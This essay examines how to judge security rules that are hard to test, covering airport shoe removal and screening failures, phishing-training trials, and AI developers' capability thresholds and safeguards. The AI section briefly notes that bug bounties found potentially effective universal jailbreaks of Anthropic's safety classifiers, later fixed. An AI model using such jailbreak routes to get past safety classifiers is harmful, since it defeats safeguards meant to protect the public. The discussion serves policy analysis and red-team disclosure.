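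Someone who had thought the two hypotheses equally likely should now give the higher rate a probability below 3%, and someone who had favoured it by nine to one should give it about 20%. These lower probabilities don't refute the claim that the rule is necessary, and Herley's reasons why a null result need not refute an improvement claim still apply.

In the United States, shoe removal was voluntary between Reid's attempt and August 2006. Stewart and Mueller found no terrorist attempt on an airliner in the country at any time after 9/11. With the invented rates, the roughly four and a half years of voluntary removal give a ratio of about 0.4, which is mild evidence against the higher rate.

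European airports provide a longer comparison, and in one respect a good one, because Reid boarded in Paris, where a US checkpoint rule wouldn't have applied to him. Anyone who wanted to repeat his attack on an American airliner could still have boarded in a country that let passengers keep their shoes on. If the American rule had been preventing regular attempts at shoe bombing, some should have occurred in Europe.

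### How low a rate the record can establish

Strong evidence against one attack every five years isn't evidence that attacks are vanishingly rare. Statisticians have a shortcut for what a run of nothing can rule out, called the *rule of three*: if no event occurs in n years, the 95% upper bound on the yearly rate is about 3/n. It follows from the formula above. The bound is the rate at which so quiet a run would have only a 5% chance, so

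exp(−rn) = 0.05, which gives rn = ln 20 ≈ 3

For nineteen years without an attack, the bound is 3/19, or about 0.16 attacks a year. That is roughly one every six years, which few travellers would find reassuring. Lowering the bound to one attack a century would take 300 years without an attack. Ten similar countries could together reach that total in thirty years, but only if bombers found all ten about equally attractive as targets.

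A few months without an attack are weak evidence. Klint argued against Duckworth that, "after almost a year" of the new policy, everything we know suggests that shoe removal doesn't meaningfully reduce risk. The policy had been in place for nine months, and with the invented rates, that long without an attack gives a likelihood ratio of about 0.87. Klint also had better arguments, including that long queues in the public part of an airport are themselves a target.

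Stewart and Mueller estimated the threat more directly. The last attempt they knew of to smuggle a bomb into an aircraft cabin in the United States was in 1985, more than thirty years earlier, so they put the historical rate at one in 30, or 3.3% a year. For what they called a very conservative estimate, they allowed for plots that began abroad and counted two attacks in the sixteen years to 2017, which is 12.5% a year, then rounded this up to 15%. That is a little lower than the upper bound of 3/16, or about 19% a year, that the rule of three gives for attempts at US airports over the same sixteen years.

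### Whether the comparison is fair

All of this assumes that attackers act at a constant rate, which they don't. In 2009 Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab boarded a US-bound flight abroad with explosives in his underwear, so a year without shoe bombs may still include other bombing attempts. If terrorists prefer other hiding places, a shoe rule has little to stop, however large the overall threat. But that preference may depend on where screeners look. If scanners find things in underwear but not in shoes, shoes become more attractive, and that gap has been public since the Inspector General's finding leaked. The European years show what attackers did under the conditions of the time, so they are weaker evidence about a checkpoint with a published weakness.

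Attackers can also choose targets outside aviation. Stewart and Mueller regard this as the most sensible adaptation, because someone who wants to kill people has an almost unlimited choice of targets. They report that none of 124 planned Islamist attacks in the United States since 9/11 was aimed at an airliner there. That could mean that airport security as a whole deters terrorists, but it doesn't show that shoe removal adds to the deterrence. A terrorist put off by the scanners, dogs and armed officers would presumably be put off without it.

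TSA chose PreCheck members because it considered them unlikely to attack, and the study that Schneier (2016) summarised in *Security Analysis of TSA PreCheck* treats this sorting as the purpose of the scheme. Although PreCheck seems to offer an even closer comparison, with the same airports and the same enemies, twelve years without an attack by vetted passengers are therefore weak evidence of what unvetted ones would do.

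The sorting was less careful than it sounds, which weakens the scheme but makes the comparison slightly better. John Roth, then the Inspector General, told Congress that TSA had also sent random members of the public through the PreCheck lanes without assessing them, and that the extra precautions meant to make up for this were often missing (*Statement of John Roth*, 2015). He added that a convicted felon who had belonged to a domestic terrorist group had received the lighter screening. But a bomber couldn't count on being sent to the right lane, so even these passengers aren't a fair test of what would happen if everyone knew their shoes wouldn't be inspected.

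Other parts of the search, such as explosives swabs, dogs or a suspicious officer, may find a shoe bomb without anyone taking off a shoe. Some airports with no general rule also make passengers remove particular footwear, and one reader of Klint's blog remembered having to take off boots at Heathrow. If these checks explain Europe's years without an attack, those years show only that the shoe rule is unnecessary where the other measures work. Noem needed this narrower claim to be true, which is why the report about the scanners was so damaging.

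Stewart and Mueller say the reduction in risk is the same whether or not passengers remove their shoes. This is a judgement rather than a finding, because their model has only a single figure for the whole checkpoint and they judge that removing shoes makes little difference to it.

### The covert tests of 2015

Undercover tests can provide some of the missing evidence, because they show what a checkpoint does when somebody tries to get past it. Fishel, Thomas and colleagues reported in *Undercover DHS Tests Find Security Failures at US Airports* (ABC News, June 2015) that screeners had failed 67 out of 70 such tests. In one, an investigator set off an alarm, and the officer who then patted him down missed the fake bomb taped to his back.

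The figure came from officials who had seen the classified results. Roth didn't confirm it in his testimony that November, but he called the results "disappointing and troubling". His auditors had tested eight airports of different sizes and found similar failures of technology, procedure and human attention at all of them. The results can't have surprised TSA, since Roth said its own internal tests had turned out similarly (Defense Daily, *TSA’s Own Covert Testing Showed Failures, DHS IG Says*).

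TSA had a standing reply to embarrassing test results. In 2013 its head described the agency's own testers as "super terrorists" who know the screening procedures and can hide things better than any real attacker. Such skill would make a high failure rate less alarming, but Roth said that auditors with no special knowledge or training had carried out his tests.

If screeners miss 67 bombs in 70, the years without an attack are evidence against there being plenty of attackers. The rule seemed impossible to assess because a checkpoint that stops nearly every bomber would produce the same record as one that no bomber visits. But with that miss rate, if there were plenty of attackers, at the invented rate of 0.2 a year, about 0.19 bombs a year would have got past the screeners. Nineteen years without one then give a likelihood ratio of about 0.03, which is almost as strong evidence against plenty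 of attackers as if there had been no checkpoint. A bomb that got on board might still fail, as Reid's did, but people would know about it.

Deterrence remains the best answer to this. A terrorist who believes that the checkpoint works will stay away even if it doesn't. That argument became harder to maintain in June 2015, when news outlets reported the failure rate. Three years later, Stewart and Mueller still knew of no attempts, though three years is too short a time to prove much. The tests also don't single out shoes, since they were designed to assess the checkpoint as a whole.

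Roth drew a different lesson from the failures. He pointed out that the intelligence services hadn't known of 17 of the 19 hijackers of 9/11, and concluded that there is no easy substitute for searching every passenger in some way. He acknowledged that intelligence foiled the liquids plot of 2006, but it can't be relied on to notice a newly recruited suicide bomber. A checkpoint that misses nearly everything urgently needs repair if attackers are coming, but if they aren't, its failures are a reason to spend less on it. Officials can't determine which is the case from the failure rate alone.

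### How much a measure has to prevent

Since nobody can establish the rate of attack precisely, Mark Stewart, an engineer, and John Mueller, a political scientist, turn the question round. They ask how high the rate would have to be for a measure to be worth its cost, and leave readers to decide whether they believe it. This is called *break-even analysis*. In their notation, slightly simplified,

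net benefit = p × L × ΔR − C

where p is the number of attacks a year that would succeed if no security measure stopped them, L is the loss from one successful attack, ΔR is the share of those attacks that this measure would prevent and the others would not, and C is the measure's yearly cost. The measure breaks even when

p × ΔR = C / L

The measure pays for itself if it lowers the yearly chance of a disaster by at least its yearly cost divided by the loss the disaster would cause.

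In *Cost-Benefit Analysis of Advanced Imaging Technology Full Body Scanners*, Stewart and Mueller (2011) applied this to the scanners that TSA was installing after the underwear bomb. They put the cost at $1.2 billion a year. They assumed that the loss from an attack would range from $2 billion, roughly the value that US officials place on 300 lives, to $50 billion, which approaches the economic damage of 9/11. The midpoint of that range is $26 billion.

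To estimate ΔR they worked through what a bomber had to overcome before there were any scanners. They gave him a 90% chance of getting past each of ten layers of security on the ground, a 50% chance that passengers and crew wouldn't stop him, a 75% chance that the bomb would go off and a 75% chance that the explosion would bring down the aircraft:

0.9^10 × 0.5 × 0.75 × 0.75 ≈ 9.8%

They then assumed that scanners would halve his chances three times over, by catching him, by forcing him to use a less reliable detonator, and by forcing him to use a smaller bomb. That leaves 1.2%, an improvement of 8.6 percentage points. They used a range of 5% to 10% to allow for error, with an average of 7.5%. The break-even rate is therefore

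p = $1.2 billion / ($26 billion × 0.075) ≈ 0.615 a year

so the scanners pay only if terrorists at US airports would mount more than one attack every two years. To be 90% confident of a net benefit, officials would have to expect between 1.6 and 3.3 attacks a year.

There were no attempts on airliners at US airports from 2002 to 2009, before TSA began rapidly installing scanners. By the rule of three, the upper bound on the rate of attempts in those eight years is 3/8, or about 0.38 a year, well below the threshold of 0.615. On these assumptions, the record was enough to conclude that the scanners probably weren't worth the money.

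The scanners would pay for themselves by preventing one such disaster about every 22 years, not every two years as the headline might suggest, because C/L is $1.2 billion divided by $26 billion, or 4.6% a year. The required number of attacks is much higher because Stewart and Mueller assume that other things would defeat nine attackers out of ten anyway. Anyone who thinks those other things are weaker, perhaps after reading about the tests of 2015, will get a lower break-even rate. When the paper allows for this by widening the range for ΔR to between 5% and 20%, the rate falls to between 0.39 and 0.53.

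The same calculation gives a rough answer for shoes. The rule mainly took up passengers' time. The newsletter The Dispatch estimated the total at 4.5 to 9 billion minutes a year, assuming a delay of five to ten minutes for every traveller. That is probably too high, because the assumed delay is based on the time PreCheck saves, and PreCheck lets people skip more than taking off their shoes. If the real delay was one minute, or about 900 million minutes a year in total, and an hour of a traveller's time is worth $20, the rule cost $300 million a year. To justify that cost when a disaster would cause a loss of $25 billion, the rule has to lower the yearly chance of a disaster by 1.2 percentage points.

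The highest attack rate consistent with nineteen years without an attack is 0.16 a year. If 7.5% of those attacks would be stopped only by the shoe rule, the same share as for the scanners, the product is 1.2% and the rule just breaks even. If the delay was five minutes, the rule costs $1.5 billion and falls far short of breaking even. These inputs are too crude to settle the matter, but someone who wants the rule back would need to argue that the delay was small, that attacks are about as frequent as the record permits, and that other screening would miss a fair number of shoe bombs. The Inspector General's report is relevant to the last point.

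### Objections to the break-even method

Dekker objected to cost-benefit sums in computer security because people often can't even guess the probability or the impact of an incident. Break-even analysis removes the need to guess the probability, but people still have to guess the impact and the effect of the measure. Stewart and Mueller got most of their later estimates of effectiveness by translating phrases such as "highly improbable" into percentages, in that case 15%. They reply that the results barely change when they double or halve these figures. In their model, a checkpoint that caught nobody would lower the overall chance of foiling a bomber only from 93.1% to 90.1%. One wrong guess therefore has little effect on the conclusion, but overestimating most of the layers of security together would have a larger one.

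The calculation also treats the layers as independent, but attackers may look for a route that avoids several of them at once. The 2018 paper covers some of these routes. With an accomplice among the airport staff, for instance, the chance of foiling the attack drops to 88.3%, which raises the bomber's chance of success from about 7% to nearly 12%.

The calculations leave out some effects that would make security measures look worse. Longer checks lead some people to drive instead of fly, and driving is far more dangerous. Stewart and Mueller cite an estimate that earlier airport measures had led to 500 or more extra road deaths a year, but they don't include such deaths in their assessment of the scanners.

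The more basic objection is about attitudes to risk. Stewart and Mueller hold that a government should be risk-neutral, meaning it should consider average losses rather than the worst case, because it can absorb a loss that would ruin an individual. Many voters would disagree when the loss is a plane full of people. In their 2018 paper, the pair partly concede this by accepting measures that return at least 33 cents for each dollar spent. Checkpoint screening and air marshals still fell short, returning 15 cents and two cents respectively, while PreCheck saved money.

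Their method also needs an upper limit on the loss. They justify $50 billion by arguing that a single bombing would do less damage than 9/11. If someone assumes a far larger loss, C/L shrinks towards zero and the measure is worth buying even if its effect is very small, which no number of years without an attack can rule out.

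## Phishing training: a measure tested in a randomised trial

Phishing is much easier to study than attacks on airliners. A phishing email looks like a message from a colleague, a bank or an IT department, but is meant to trick the reader into giving up a password or running malicious software. Such emails are common, and researchers can send harmless imitations and record who falls for them. Phishing training, which teaches employees to recognise these emails, is therefore one of the few security measures that researchers have tested in a large randomised trial.

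The training usually takes two forms. In annual training, employees watch videos and answer quizzes about security in general. In *embedded* training, the employer sends simulated phishing emails, and anyone who clicks a link in one sees a page that explains the mistake.

Many organisations have little choice about phishing training. Rozema and Davis (2025), in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, list some of the rules behind it. HIPAA, the US law on health records, requires healthcare organisations to train staff in security awareness, and the payment card industry's standard and the international standard ISO 27001 call for similar programmes. Insurers often require phishing training before they will cover a company against cyberattacks, according to SC Media's *Black Hat*. Custom matters too. Security staff interviewed for IT Brew's *Where a phishing test goes wrong* still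 gave phishing tests an important role, even after the trial described below.

### The trial at UC San Diego Health

UC San Diego Health, a large medical centre, used both forms of training. In 2023 it randomly divided its employees into five groups and sent each employee one simulated phishing email a month for eight months. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (2025), Ho, Mirian and colleagues analysed the results for 19,789 people. The campaigns used ten different emails, including a notice about a suspended Outlook account, a traffic ticket and a change to the vacation policy.

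The five groups differed in what employees saw after a click. One group saw an error page that didn't mention phishing. A second saw a page of general advice, and a third worked through questions about an example email. The other two groups saw either the advice page or the exercise, rewritten around the email they had just clicked on. People from all five groups received each of the ten emails, so no kind of training could look worse just because its group got harder emails.

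The trained groups did slightly better. Averaged over the ten emails, 12.04% of them clicked, compared with 13.76% of the untrained group. The widely reported figure of 1.7% is the difference between these rates in percentage points, or about one fewer click for every 58 emails. The effect looks larger in relative terms, with the researchers finding that training lowered the odds of clicking by 9.5% after adjusting for the email, the month and each person's earlier failures. UC San Diego's own summary, *Cybersecurity Training Programs Don’t Prevent Employees from Falling for Phishing Scams*, gives the reduction in the likelihood of clicking as 2%, which a reader could easily mistake for the relative reduction.

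The choice of email made far more difference than the training, as five of the ten show:

| Simulated email | Untrained group who clicked | Range across the four trained groups |
|---|---|---|
| Change to vacation policy | 31.0% | 29.9% to 32.0% |
| Traffic ticket | 20.4% | 16.4% to 20.1% |
| Document to sign | 11.1% | 9.8% to 10.2% |
| Problem with login account | 3.4% | 1.0% to 1.3% |
| Outlook password reset | 1.6% | 1.5% to 2.4% |

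By the eighth month, 56% of all employees had clicked at least once.

One reason for the small effect is that people saw the training only if they clicked, so about 43% of those in the trained groups never saw it. Most of the others spent little time on it. Depending on the version, the median visit to the training page lasted between 0 and 10 seconds, and 37% to 51% of visits were recorded as lasting zero seconds, though some of these may have come from browsers that blocked the timer. More than three-quarters of visits lasted under a minute, and employees finished the training and pressed the button to confirm it in only 24% of visits.

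People who had finished an interactive exercise had 19% lower odds of clicking on a later email than people who had been offered one but hadn't finished it. Finishing wasn't randomly assigned, and conscientious employees may be both more likely to finish an exercise and less likely to click. Ho and colleagues doubt that this fully explains the difference, because people who finished a static page showed no such advantage. Each further static page that someone completed was associated with 18.5% higher odds of clicking. But only people who failed several times could complete several pages, so that figure may also reflect their existing tendency to click.

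The researchers couldn't randomise the annual course, because the medical centre required everyone to take it. Instead they compared employees by how long ago they had taken it. Employees who were overdue for the course clicked about as often as those who had taken it within the past month. Earlier studies had found that people forget such lessons within months, so if the course worked, those who had just finished it should have clicked less. Each additional 30 days since the course multiplied the odds of clicking by 0.998, a slight decrease that was not statistically significant (p = 0.06).

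This is weaker evidence than the randomised comparison, because people who put off a compulsory course may differ from those who take it promptly. A defender could also say that recent trainees do no better because the benefit lasts for years, but that would be a reason not to repeat the course every year.

### A condition that researchers can create

Herley asks people who defend a measure to state a condition under which it must make a visible difference. For phishing training, the condition is that a phishing email arrives, and the medical centre could send one to almost everyone in the trial every month.

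The trial's design answers the usual excuses for a null result. The medical centre had set its email filter to let the simulated emails through, so the trial tested training as a back-up after the main defence had failed. The medical centre also played the attacker, so the result can't be explained by attackers moving on to an easier method. The attacks were common enough to reveal an effect. The researchers had calculated that 2,693 people per group would give a 90% chance of detecting a difference of five percentage points, and each group had about 3,950.

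The trial found that embedded training reduced clicks, so it didn't refute the claim that such training helps. But it also measured the size of the effect, and Herley complains that necessity claims never come with such a figure. An employer can use it to consider whether preventing one click in every 58 emails is worth the money and the staff's time. Ho and colleagues think an organisation with limited resources would probably do better to buy technical protection, such as hardware login keys or password managers that fill in a password only on the correct website.

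### Replies to the trial

One reply is that a simulated click is not a breach, as Ho and colleagues acknowledge. Someone who clicks may still notice that the login page is fake and close it, so training could prevent stolen passwords without preventing many clicks. Researchers can test this by recording who enters a password after clicking. But even if training does better on that measure, clicks still matter. John Wilson of the security company Fortra, quoted in Help Net Security's *The best-funded companies open the most phishing attachments* (2026), considers the click rate the most important measure of training, because a single click can install malicious software without anyone typing a password.

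Another reply is that better training would work. In *Traditional phishing training doesn't work* (2025), Phished, a company that sells protection against phishing, welcomed the trial as proof of what it had been saying for years and recommended its own product. Ho and colleagues accept that very different methods, such as individual lessons from a live instructor, might do much better. The claim that proper training works is testable if its supporters describe that training before they see the results. Otherwise it can't be refuted, because they can say that any training that fails wasn't proper.

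One proposal is to make the training compulsory. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues, 2025) followed more than 1,300 employees of a European holding company for a year. Anyone who failed a simulation had to complete a short course before returning to normal work. The failure rate fell from 8.5% in January to an average of 4.2% in the last quarter, and the researchers credited the training. But there was no comparison group without the training, so nobody knows what the rate would have been otherwise. The emails also varied in how many people they fooled, from 36% of recipients to none.

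Tóth and colleagues also report that about 70% of those who failed once never failed again, and they conclude that feedback made people 70% less likely to repeat the mistake. That doesn't follow. Across the study, 5.1% of phishing emails succeeded. A typical person who had just failed had perhaps five emails left. At that rate, the chance of avoiding all five without training would be 0.949^5, or about 77%.

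Vendors' figures have the same weakness on a larger scale. KnowBe4, which supplied the annual course at UC San Diego Health, claims that organisations reduce their susceptibility to phishing by 79% after a year of training. IT-Online's *Security awareness training can curb phishing* (2026) attributes the figure to 42 million simulations at 64,000 organisations and mentions no untrained group. Going by the San Diego results, a company that sent the vacation email in January and the Outlook email in December could report a 94% fall in a before-and-after comparison even if nobody had learned anything.

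Rozema and Davis randomly assigned staff at an American financial technology company to lecture videos, the same videos followed by interactive exercises, or no training until the study was over. The training was compulsory and came before the test, so people couldn't avoid it by closing a page. Each of the 12,511 participants then received one simulated phishing email. HeadTopics' *「フィッシング対策訓練」って実効性あるの？*, a Japanese press report, gives the click rates as 9.8% without training, 10.6% after the lectures and 10.4% after the exercises. The differences weren't statistically significant (p = 0.450).

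The paper's title, which states that training still doesn't work, is stronger than this result justifies. The untrained group had only 462 people, so the margin of error was almost three percentage points either way. The study could easily have missed a benefit as small as the one in San Diego. The group was small because the company required most employees to take annual training for compliance. The annual course in San Diego had no untrained group, for much the same reason. Rules that treat training as necessary therefore make it harder to collect evidence that could count against it.

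Some details of the training page may matter more than whether people read it. In *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026) analysed 17 campaigns at a large research university. Employees who clicked on one email, and so saw a training page, clicked on the next one 20% of the time, against 9% for those who hadn't clicked. Most of this gap reflects lasting differences between people. After adjusting for those, the researchers estimated that a click and the page that followed it raised the chance of another click by between 1.4 and 7.1 percentage points. The increase largely disappeared with pages that discussed emotions and mental shortcuts, or that urged people to report suspicious emails. Since everyone who clicked saw some page, the study can't show that any page is better than none, but these designs are worth testing in a trial.

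The third reply is that reporting matters more than clicking. If one employee reports a phishing email quickly, the security team can delete it from everyone else's inbox. Ho and colleagues didn't study reporting, so their trial leaves this possibility open. Rozema and Davis first announced, in a poster called *Does Phishing Training Work?* (2025), that interactive training increased reporting by 37% among about 4,000 participants. In the full study, 9.9% of people who had done the exercises reported the email, compared with 8.9% of untrained people, and the difference was not significant. So the claim about reporting was testable, and the first large test gave it little support, though the untrained group was again too small to rule out a modest benefit.

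People who make this reply also need to say which figure should improve. In Help Net Security's *Companies may be measuring phishing resilience the wrong way* (2026), the training company Pistachio highlights the ratio of reports to clicks, which rose to 1.8 for organisations at the twelve-month stage of its programme. But between the six-month and twelve-month stages, the number of reports fell by 19%, and the ratio improved only because clicks fell by 27%. Anyone who believes that reports protect an organisation could see the drop in reports as a bad result.

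### How large a trial of a rare attack would have to be

Trials of phishing training are practical because clicks are common. Suppose instead that researchers want to know whether a measure halves the rate of a rare attack. They want an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it exists, and they accept a 5% chance of finding a difference when there is none. If attacks are independent of one another, each group needs about

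n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (r₁ + r₂) / (r₁ − r₂)²

user-years, where r₁ is the yearly rate without the measure and r₂ is the rate with it. The figures 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. For an attack that hits one user in a million each year, and a measure that halves this,

n ≈ 7.85 × 0.0000015 / 0.0000005² ≈ 47 million

The researchers would have to follow 47 million people in each group for a year, or 4.7 million for ten years. They would then expect about 47 attacks in one group and 23 or 24 in the other. By a similar calculation, only about 430 people per group are needed to detect a halving of a 10% click rate.

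A trial of airport shoe removal would face a worse obstacle than the number of people required. At the hypothetical rate of one attack every five years, researchers would need about 235 years of data from countries with the rule and another 235 from countries without it. About 70 attacks would have to succeed before researchers could tell the two groups apart, and no government would run such an experiment.

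Researchers can sometimes test a common step that can lead to a rare harm, such as clicking on a phishing email or a novice succeeding at laboratory work with an AI system's help. They then need separate evidence of how often that step leads to the harm.

### Evidence from insurance claims

Insurers can study harm more directly, because they know which of their customers have suffered losses. Woods and Seymour (2024), in *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?*, reviewed 18 studies, 11 from industry and 7 from academics, of how security measures relate to incidents at real organisations. The studies drew on insurance claims, questionnaires, scans of the computers that companies expose to the internet, and internal records from firms such as Microsoft and Google. Each study measured things differently, so Woods and Seymour couldn't compare effect sizes directly. Instead, they looked for security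 measures that repeatedly ranked near the top.

Managing the *attack surface*, the parts of an organisation's systems that an attacker could try to exploit, came first. This includes closing unused network connections and switching off unneeded services. Installing security updates promptly came second.

Training ranked in the middle of the eleven measures covered by one of the industry studies, from the insurance broker Marsh. Marsh asked organisations whether they used each measure, and divided the probability of a claim among those that answered no by the probability among those that answered yes. The ratio was 5.58 for "hardening", which means configuring systems to give attackers fewer openings. It was 1.76 for training and only 1.44 for multi-factor authentication, which requires something besides a password to log in.

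Taken at face value, a ratio of 1.76 means that organisations with training were 43% less likely to make a claim. That is hard to reconcile with a trial in which training lowered the odds of a click by 9.5%. Ho and colleagues cite an IBM study that traced 16% of breaches to phishing. If phishing causes a similar share of claims, even training that stopped every phishing attack couldn't reduce claims by 43% unless it also prevented many attacks of other kinds.

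A likelier explanation is that organisations which train their staff also do other things well. Woods and Seymour give an example of this *confounding*. Among organisations hit by ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, 69% of those with multi-factor authentication paid, compared with 81% of those without it. Multi-factor authentication adds a login step, which does nothing to recover locked files, so having it was probably a sign of a better-run organisation. Confounding can also make a good measure look bad. Financial firms, for example, buy the best protection and still suffer many attacks, because more criminals target them.

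There are similar reasons to doubt the top of the ranking. Large organisations have more systems to attack. In one study of web-hosting companies, the number of addresses and domains they managed explained 71% of the variation in abuse of their networks, and adding dozens of security indicators explained only another 3%. Researchers have also tended to study what they can see from outside a company, which favours measures such as prompt updates over training or internal monitoring.

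Commercial interests could also bias the evidence. A vendor is unlikely to publish a study showing that its own product doesn't work, and much of the evidence comes from insurers and brokers, who didn't examine whether insurance itself helps. Woods and Seymour declare no conflict of interest. They are somewhat reassured that the best-performing measures are routine maintenance, which is hard to sell.

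They conclude that the evidence doesn't support making any specific measure compulsory, because how an organisation carries out a measure seems to matter more than whether it has one. Even prompt software updates would make a poor blanket rule, because attackers exploit only about 5% of known software flaws, and a company that had to repair all of them by a deadline would waste much of its effort. The US government instead publishes a list of flaws that attackers are known to have used, and companies can repair those first.

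An insurer that requires phishing training could measure the requirement's effect by waiving it for randomly chosen customers. One insurer in the review, At-Bay, reported a claims frequency of 0.12% across all organisations. If untrained firms made claims at that rate each year, an insurer would need to follow about 55,000 firms in each group for a year to detect an effect as large as Marsh's ratio suggests. Detecting an effect as small as the one in San Diego would require far more firms.

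## AI capability thresholds: safeguards switched on because a danger could not be ruled out

Some AI developers worry that a model could help somebody build a biological weapon or mount a large attack on computer systems. They have to decide how to protect a model before that happens, so they test what it can do. A *capability threshold* is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer has said it will apply stronger *safeguards*, meaning security measures on AI systems. Developers often can't tell from the tests whether a model has reached the threshold. In 2025 and 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI switched on stronger safeguards for several models while saying they didn't know whether those models had reached it.

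### How a threshold works

Twelve companies published rules of this kind after a 2024 summit on AI in Seoul. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored all twelve on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They think a good rule has an if-then form. If a measurable sign of danger reaches a stated level, a measurable sign that the safeguards work must reach a matching level, and a developer that can't achieve this should pause. The companies' rules fell well short of this standard, with a top score of 34%, for Anthropic, and a median of 18%. All twelve scored below 25% on stating how much risk they would accept, partly because they often used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure them.

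Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy groups safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-2 is the baseline and includes training a model to refuse dangerous requests. ASL-3 adds protection against capable attackers other than governments. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), a model reaches the relevant threshold if it could "significantly assist" people with a basic scientific or technical education who want to acquire, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The definition does not quantify "significantly".

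Anthropic explained in a post about the decision that the policy also requires ASL-3 safeguards if the company hasn't yet determined that a model is far enough below the threshold. The burden of proof therefore falls on anyone who wants to release the model without them.

### Four decisions

Anthropic first applied ASL-3 in May 2025, to Claude Opus 4. The model had done clearly better than its predecessor on some tasks used as proxies for weapons work, and some outside testers said its performance was different in kind from that of any model they had tested. Anthropic also had reasons that didn't depend on Opus 4's abilities. It wanted the safeguards ready before a model required them, and it expected to improve them by running them. Anthropic released a less capable model, Claude Sonnet 4, at the same time under ASL-2. It could rule out the danger for that model because Sonnet 4's gains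 hadn't brought it near the threshold.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework rates a model High in biology, one level below Critical, if it could meaningfully help a novice create severe harm. OpenAI gave this rating in July 2025 to ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and operate software for its user. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports mixed evidence. The agent correctly answered four of ten very hard questions that depended on searching the scientific literature, while an earlier model, o3, had averaged 1.5. But it scored below the median expert on a test of finding errors in laboratory procedures. Seven biologists and security experts who tried it for several hours thought it could compress days of research into minutes, but they also found wrong details that could set a semi-experienced person back by months.

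OpenAI argued that recent improvements might each look minor but could together push a model past the threshold. This is a sensible precaution, because a developer that compared each model only with the previous one might never notice when a model passed it. But OpenAI didn't say how much total improvement would be enough, so nobody could use the argument to show that a model was still below the threshold.

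In February 2026 OpenAI gave its first High rating for cyberattacks, to a programming model called GPT-5.3-Codex. A model rated High removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for instance by carrying out a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target by itself. OpenAI had studied past incidents that did severe harm and found that each one required three skills: finding serious flaws in software, automating an attack from start to finish, and working consistently. It matched each skill with a benchmark. According to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), a model must do well on all three benchmarks to count as High, but doing well doesn't prove that it is High. For example, the simulated networks in one of the tests have no defenders who might interrupt the attack.

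GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass every benchmark, though perhaps by a small margin. Its predecessor had failed on consistency. On the benchmark that OpenAI associates with consistency, the predecessor scored 87% and GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90%. The newer model attempted 34 challenges three times each, so the gap is about three of its 102 attempts.

Six months later, OpenAI faced the same question about its highest risk level, Critical. In August 2026, Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* that the company could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached that level. On 1 September, OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* that the model was Critical, the first to get that rating for cyberattacks. Two days later, OpenAI began a limited release and gave only a small group of testers access to the model's full hacking abilities.

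### Ignorance and necessity in the announcements

The announcements have similar wording:

| Model | What the developer said it didn't know | What it decided |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | It "could not rule out the need for the ASL-3 Standard" | ASL-3 safeguards "as a precautionary measure" |
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | It lacked "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice | High safeguards, as "a precautionary approach" |
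| GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | It "cannot rule out the possibility" that the model reaches High | High safeguards, as "a necessary precaution" |
| GPT-6 Astra, August 2026 | It "cannot rule out" Critical | Stricter internal controls, then a Critical rating in September |

In the middle column, the developer describes what it knows. It doesn't claim that the model would be dangerous without the safeguards, and Anthropic said it had not yet determined whether Opus 4 required them. The necessity claim is in the policy behind the announcement, which commits Anthropic not to train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm unless it has measures that keep the risk acceptable. Applying that rule to a particular model requires knowing whether the model is capable of such harm. Anthropic didn't know this about Opus 4, so it acted as though the model were capable.

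OpenAI's phrase "a necessary precaution" is harder to interpret. It could mean that the company's own framework requires the safeguards, which anyone can check by reading the framework. Or it could mean that releasing the model without them would be dangerous, but OpenAI says in the same document that it can't be certain the model has the abilities that would make it dangerous.

"We cannot rule it out" is close to "a bad outcome can occur", a form of justification that nothing can refute. OpenAI's three benchmarks improve on it because the company can rule out the High level if a model fails any of them, as GPT-5.2-Codex did. But if a model passes all three, OpenAI describes no further test that could show it is below High.

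OpenAI also treats its test results as a lower bound on what a model can do, since a better prompt or better tools might get more out of it. When deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold, it counts refusals as correct answers so that they can't hide what the model is able to do. Both choices make sense for a company that is trying not to miss a danger, but they mean that a high score can show that a model is able to carry out an attack, while a low score can't rule this out, because a more skilful user might get the model to succeed.

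Claims that the safeguards are good enough are much easier to refute. Anthropic's main safeguard for Opus 4 is a set of *classifiers*, separate language models that read requests and answers and block a narrow range of information about biological weapons. Anthropic offers rewards for finding a universal jailbreak, a prompting method that reliably gets past the model's defences. The rewards and other testing turned up a few potentially effective jailbreaks, which Anthropic then fixed. The rewards don't cover showing that the classifiers weren't needed. Outsiders may also be unable to tell whether a safeguard exists at all. A blog post on OpenAI's July launch, *ChatGPT Agent*, complained that a claim to have implemented the framework's High-level security would be "basically unfalsifiable from the outside".

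### A trial with laboratory novices

The claim that a model helps novices is testable, and Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested it in the summer of 2025 for *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks, the participants worked in a real laboratory on five tasks that together model the construction of a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody taught them how to do the tasks, and they had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The people judging the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

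*Uplift* is how much an AI system improves a person's success at a harmful task compared with what they could manage without it. The models in the trial ran without safety classifiers, so the trial measured the uplift from an unprotected model compared with using the internet. That is the relevant comparison for deciding whether a safeguard is needed.

Few people in either group finished the core sequence of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.759). The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times that of the other group, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

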